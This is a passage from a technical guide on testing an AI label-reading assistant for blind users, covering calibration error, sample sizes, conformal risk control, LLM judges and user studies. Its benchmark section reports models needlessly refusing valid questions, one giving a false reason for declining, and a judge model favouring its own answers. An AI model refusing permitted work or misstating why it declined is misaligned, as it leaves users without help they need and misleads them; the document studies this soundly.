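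The calibration error given earlier for the training methods, known in full as expected calibration error or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) calls it the canonical metric. For N readings in groups of size n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

An assistant can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be seriously overconfident about some readings. Suppose it reads 1,000 doses and 1,000 brand names, and states either 90% or 70% confidence in each reading.

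| Stated confidence | Doses correct | Brand names correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 of 500 (80%) | 500 of 500 (100%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| 70% | 275 of 500 (55%) | 425 of 500 (85%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| ECE | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

The overall diagram is perfect because the two kinds of error cancel out. Someone who hears that a dose is 90% certain will expect one such reading in ten to be wrong, but one in five is. The assistant will also lead people to check brand names that it always reads correctly.

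*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) makes the same point with questions about US state capitals and academic citations. A model can be perfectly calibrated overall while being overconfident about the citations and underconfident about the capitals. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* shows this in real data, where the overall ECE was lower than the ECE for most individual subject areas.

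The tester should therefore calculate ECE separately for each critical field, language and type of package. But a developer might not think to check some groups, such as labels with silver lettering on a dark background. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a way to find groups of inputs on which a model is overconfident or underconfident, without defining the groups in advance.

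Many assistants hedge in words and never state a probability. The tester can group those replies by wording and measure how often each group is right. If "It's 200 mg" is right 99% of the time and "It looks like 200 mg" is right 98% of the time, the listener learns almost nothing from the hedge.

If a model's confidence scores for doses are too high, a developer can often correct them without retraining the model. Kumar cut calibration error by 89% on a new collection of documents by refitting the scoring layer on about 165 marked samples. That many samples are enough to correct a gap of ten percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but too few to check whether a stated confidence of 99.9% is accurate.

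### How many labels the test needs

If an assistant makes no errors on n independent labels, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 allergens, an assistant must therefore read about 3,000 labels without missing one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which applies the same statistics to safety tests of AI models, gives the exact figure as 2,995. All 3,000 labels must list the allergen, because the assistant can only miss an allergen that is present. If the allergen is nuts, and one in five of users' photographs shows a product with nuts, the developer would have to collect 15,000 photographs or seek out products with nuts.

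One miss in 3,000 labels raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, and the developer would need about 4,750 labels in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 0.1%. A good assistant can easily fail the test.

| True miss rate | Chance of no misses in 3,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% |

An assistant with half the target error rate would still fail the test 78% of the time. The developer should set the number of labels before testing, because adding labels until the result looks good invalidates the bound.

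The calculation also assumes that the labels are independent. Photographs of the same jar are not, because a model that can't read the jar's lettering may fail on all of them. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of photographs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of photographs per package and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 300 packages, ten photographs of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 photographs are equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 545, and even a perfect score only shows a miss rate below roughly 0.55%. The correlation could well be high, since Kelly and colleagues found that models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore buy more products and take fewer photographs of each.

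Comparing two versions of an assistant takes even more labels. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 trials of each version. Testing both versions on the same photographs should reduce that number.

### Setting the cutoff with conformal risk control

The calculations above test a finished assistant. Conformal risk control uses test labels to choose how cautious the assistant should be. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that the method keeps the average rate of a chosen error below a target, whatever model produced the scores.

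Suppose the model gives each label a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of nuts, and the assistant warns the user if the score reaches a cutoff. A lower cutoff means fewer missed allergens and more false alarms. The developer takes n labels that contain nuts, none of them used in training, and counts the misses k at each possible cutoff. The method picks the highest cutoff for which:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

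Here α is the target miss rate. With 999 labels, the cutoff can allow up to nine misses if the target is 1%, and none if it is 0.1%. With fewer than 999 labels, no cutoff meets the 0.1% target, and the assistant would have to warn about nuts on every label.

This takes only a third as many labels as the 3,000-label test because the guarantee is weaker. It limits the miss rate on average over all the sets of labels the developer might have collected, so the cutoff from any one set can exceed that limit. In one of the paper's examples, the method marked tumours in medical images with a target of missing at most 10% of the tumour pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many splits were slightly above the target. A developer who wants firmer evidence about the chosen cutoff needs a second set of labels,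 because the first set determined it.

The method also requires a type of error that never becomes more common as the assistant becomes more cautious. Missed allergens qualify. Selective risk, the error rate among the readings the assistant does give, may not, because a stricter threshold can remove proportionally more right readings than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to measures like selective risk. A simpler option is to limit wrong readings as a share of all labels, since that share cannot rise as the assistant abstains more.

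### If users' photographs differ from the test set

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which here means that the next photograph is as likely to resemble any test photograph as the test photographs are to resemble each other. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that this assumption may fail in practice and develops a variant of conformal risk control for such cases.

A small change in the photographs can raise the miss rate sharply. Suppose the assistant misses 0.1% of allergens in photographs like those in the test set and 5% in dim ones, which the test set lacks. If 20% of users' photographs are dim, the overall miss rate is 1.08%, nearly eleven times the target.

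If the test set contains some dim photographs but too few, the developer can give them more weight. For example, if they make up 5% of the test set but 20% of users' photographs, each one should count four times. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that software can estimate such weights from users' photographs without anyone marking the correct answers. This is useful because an app receives many photographs, and few of them come with a correct answer.

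Weighting can't help with a kind of photograph that is missing from the test set. If the set has no Thai labels, the guarantee doesn't cover them. An overall guarantee can also hide a high miss rate in one language, just as overall calibration can hide overconfidence about doses. The developer could set a cutoff for each language, but a 0.1% target would then require 999 labels with the allergen for each one.

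### Can models recognise an unanswerable question?

VeriOCRBench, a benchmark described in *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026), tests something close to the missing-panel case. It includes 1,600 questions that can't be answered as asked, about pictures of packaging, receipts, posters and other things with text. Some ask about text that has been blurred or hidden, while others mention text that doesn't exist or give a false figure. Another 200 questions are valid and are used to measure needless refusals.

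The researchers asked each question twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction to first check whether it could be answered. The table shows five of the 15 vision-language models.

| Model | Spotted, no instruction | Spotted, with instruction | Spotted and gave the right reason, with instruction | Valid questions refused, no instruction | Valid questions refused, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
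| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50% | 85% | 76% | 0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 | 15% | 84% | 77% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25% | 89% | 81% | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 25% | 96% | 83% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% | 62% | 7% | 17% | 79.5% |

Most models could recognise a flawed question when told to look for flaws, but seldom did so unprompted. Questions about masked or cropped text, such as an ingredients list cut off in a photo, were especially hard. Without the instruction, no model spotted the flaw in more than 21% of these questions. With it, GPT-5 spotted 68% but gave the right reason for only 49%.

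Giving the wrong reason for not answering can waste a user's time. In one example, GPT-5 was asked about an "Economist's Commentary" that didn't exist and replied that the text was illegible. A blind user who got the same reply about an allergy warning might keep photographing a packet that has no warning on it.

The instruction also causes more trouble in everyday use than the table suggests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. At GPT-5's rates, the assistant would rightly decline 84 of them but also refuse 86 of the 900 valid ones, so about half of its refusals would be needless. A milder instruction, to check only if necessary, cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's needless refusals from 79.5% to 19.5% and raised the share of flawed questions it spotted to 81%. The milder instruction also cut GPT-4o's needless refusals, from 15.5% to 2.5%, but the share of flawed questions it spotted fell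 from 81% to 61%. Developers can't assume that wording that works for one model will work for another.

These models all predate those of late 2026, and the questions required calculation or comparison as well as reading. The detection rates may also be too high because GPT-4o marked the replies. In a check of 286 replies, it counted 136 as challenging the question, while people counted 101.

### Using a model to mark the replies

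Marking thousands of spoken-style replies by hand is slow, so developers often use another model as a judge. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models judge assistance for blind people. Their benchmark has 312,365 judgments based on questions about videos of walking, indoor scenes and handling objects.

In the main task, the researchers planted one error in a good reply and asked the judge which of 12 kinds of error it contained. The judge could give two answers and was right if either matched, so random guessing would score about 17%. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 52.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was second at 45.9%. The best open model scored 24.6%. When a reply contained two errors, GPT-5.4 identified both only 21% of the time.

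Omissions were among the hardest errors to identify, and a missed allergen is often an omission. Naming the kind of error is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so the scores understate how often a judge would object to a bad reply. Even so, when shown each pair of replies in both orders, GPT-5.4 consistently preferred the good reply to the one with a planted error in only 65% of pairs.

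GPT-5.4 also chose its own answer over the reference answer 94.2% of the time. Some of its answers may have been better, so this figure may overstate the bias, but it is still a good reason not to let a model grade its own replies. Some open models had a different bias. MiniCPM-V4.5, for example, chose a longer, repetitive version of the same answer in 80% of pairs, which would reward the padding that makes a spoken warning hard to pick out.

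For labels, the developer can give the judge the recorded text of every critical field, so that it only has to compare two pieces of text instead of finding the allergen in the photograph. People should still check a sample that includes replies the judge passed, because checking only the rejected ones would never reveal an omission the judge missed.

### What listeners do next

An assistant can hedge on the right labels and still fail if the listener takes the wrong dose. Zhao and colleagues asked two blind or low-vision people to each compare 20 pairs of replies and choose the one they preferred in each pair. This test can show which replies sound clear and helpful, but it doesn't measure what people would do.

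A better test would give screen-reader users mock packages, let them question the assistant, and ask them to choose whether to take a stated dose, take another photograph, call the pharmacy, or put the packet back. They should use their own speech settings and be free to stop a reply partway through. The packages should be empty or contain something harmless, and nobody should eat or take anything. Some replies must contain errors, so the researchers should explain this afterwards and make sure no one leaves with false information about a real product.

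The main result should be how often people choose a dangerous action after a wrong reading, with and without the hedge. The researchers should also count needless calls and photographs after correct readings. If a hedge cut dangerous choices from 30% to 15%, the study would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the studies of blind people described earlier had 15 to 26 participants. Testing each person on several labels would reduce the number of people needed.

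The effect of a hedge depends on both the model and the listener. Suppose an assistant misreads 2% of doses and hedges on 80% of those, and listeners respond safely to 70% of the hedges. If they act on every other wrong reading, 0.88% of all dose questions end in a wrong dose. Hedging on every misreading would cut this to 0.60%. Wording that raised safe responses to 90% would instead cut it to 0.56%, with no change to the model.

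A field trial like the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues can then show whether people behave the same way at home. A trial for labels could also ask participants what they did after each answer and collect a sharp picture of the whole package. If the assistant misread a medicine, someone should tell the participant the same day.

### After release

Users need an easy way to report a wrong reading, such as a spoken command that works while the reply is still playing. With the user's permission, the report should include the photograph, the full reply and the model version. Developers can add confirmed errors to the next test set.

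The number of reports can't show how often errors occur, because people report only the mistakes they notice. Ten reports in a month might mean 20 errors or 2,000. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to state how common a side effect is.

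To estimate the error rate, the developer should have people check a random sample of answers, taken with users' consent. The sample should include many "no nuts" answers and doses given without a hedge, since users are least likely to question those. If people check 300 "no nuts" answers against the full packaging and find no errors, probably fewer than about 1% of such answers are wrong.

The developer should also track how often the assistant hedges on each field. A sudden drop might mean that a new model reads better, or that it has started to guess. Rerunning the full test after every change of model, OCR program or instructions can show which. If the app relies on another company's model, the developer should keep it on a fixed version where possible, so that users don't get an update until the full test is complete.
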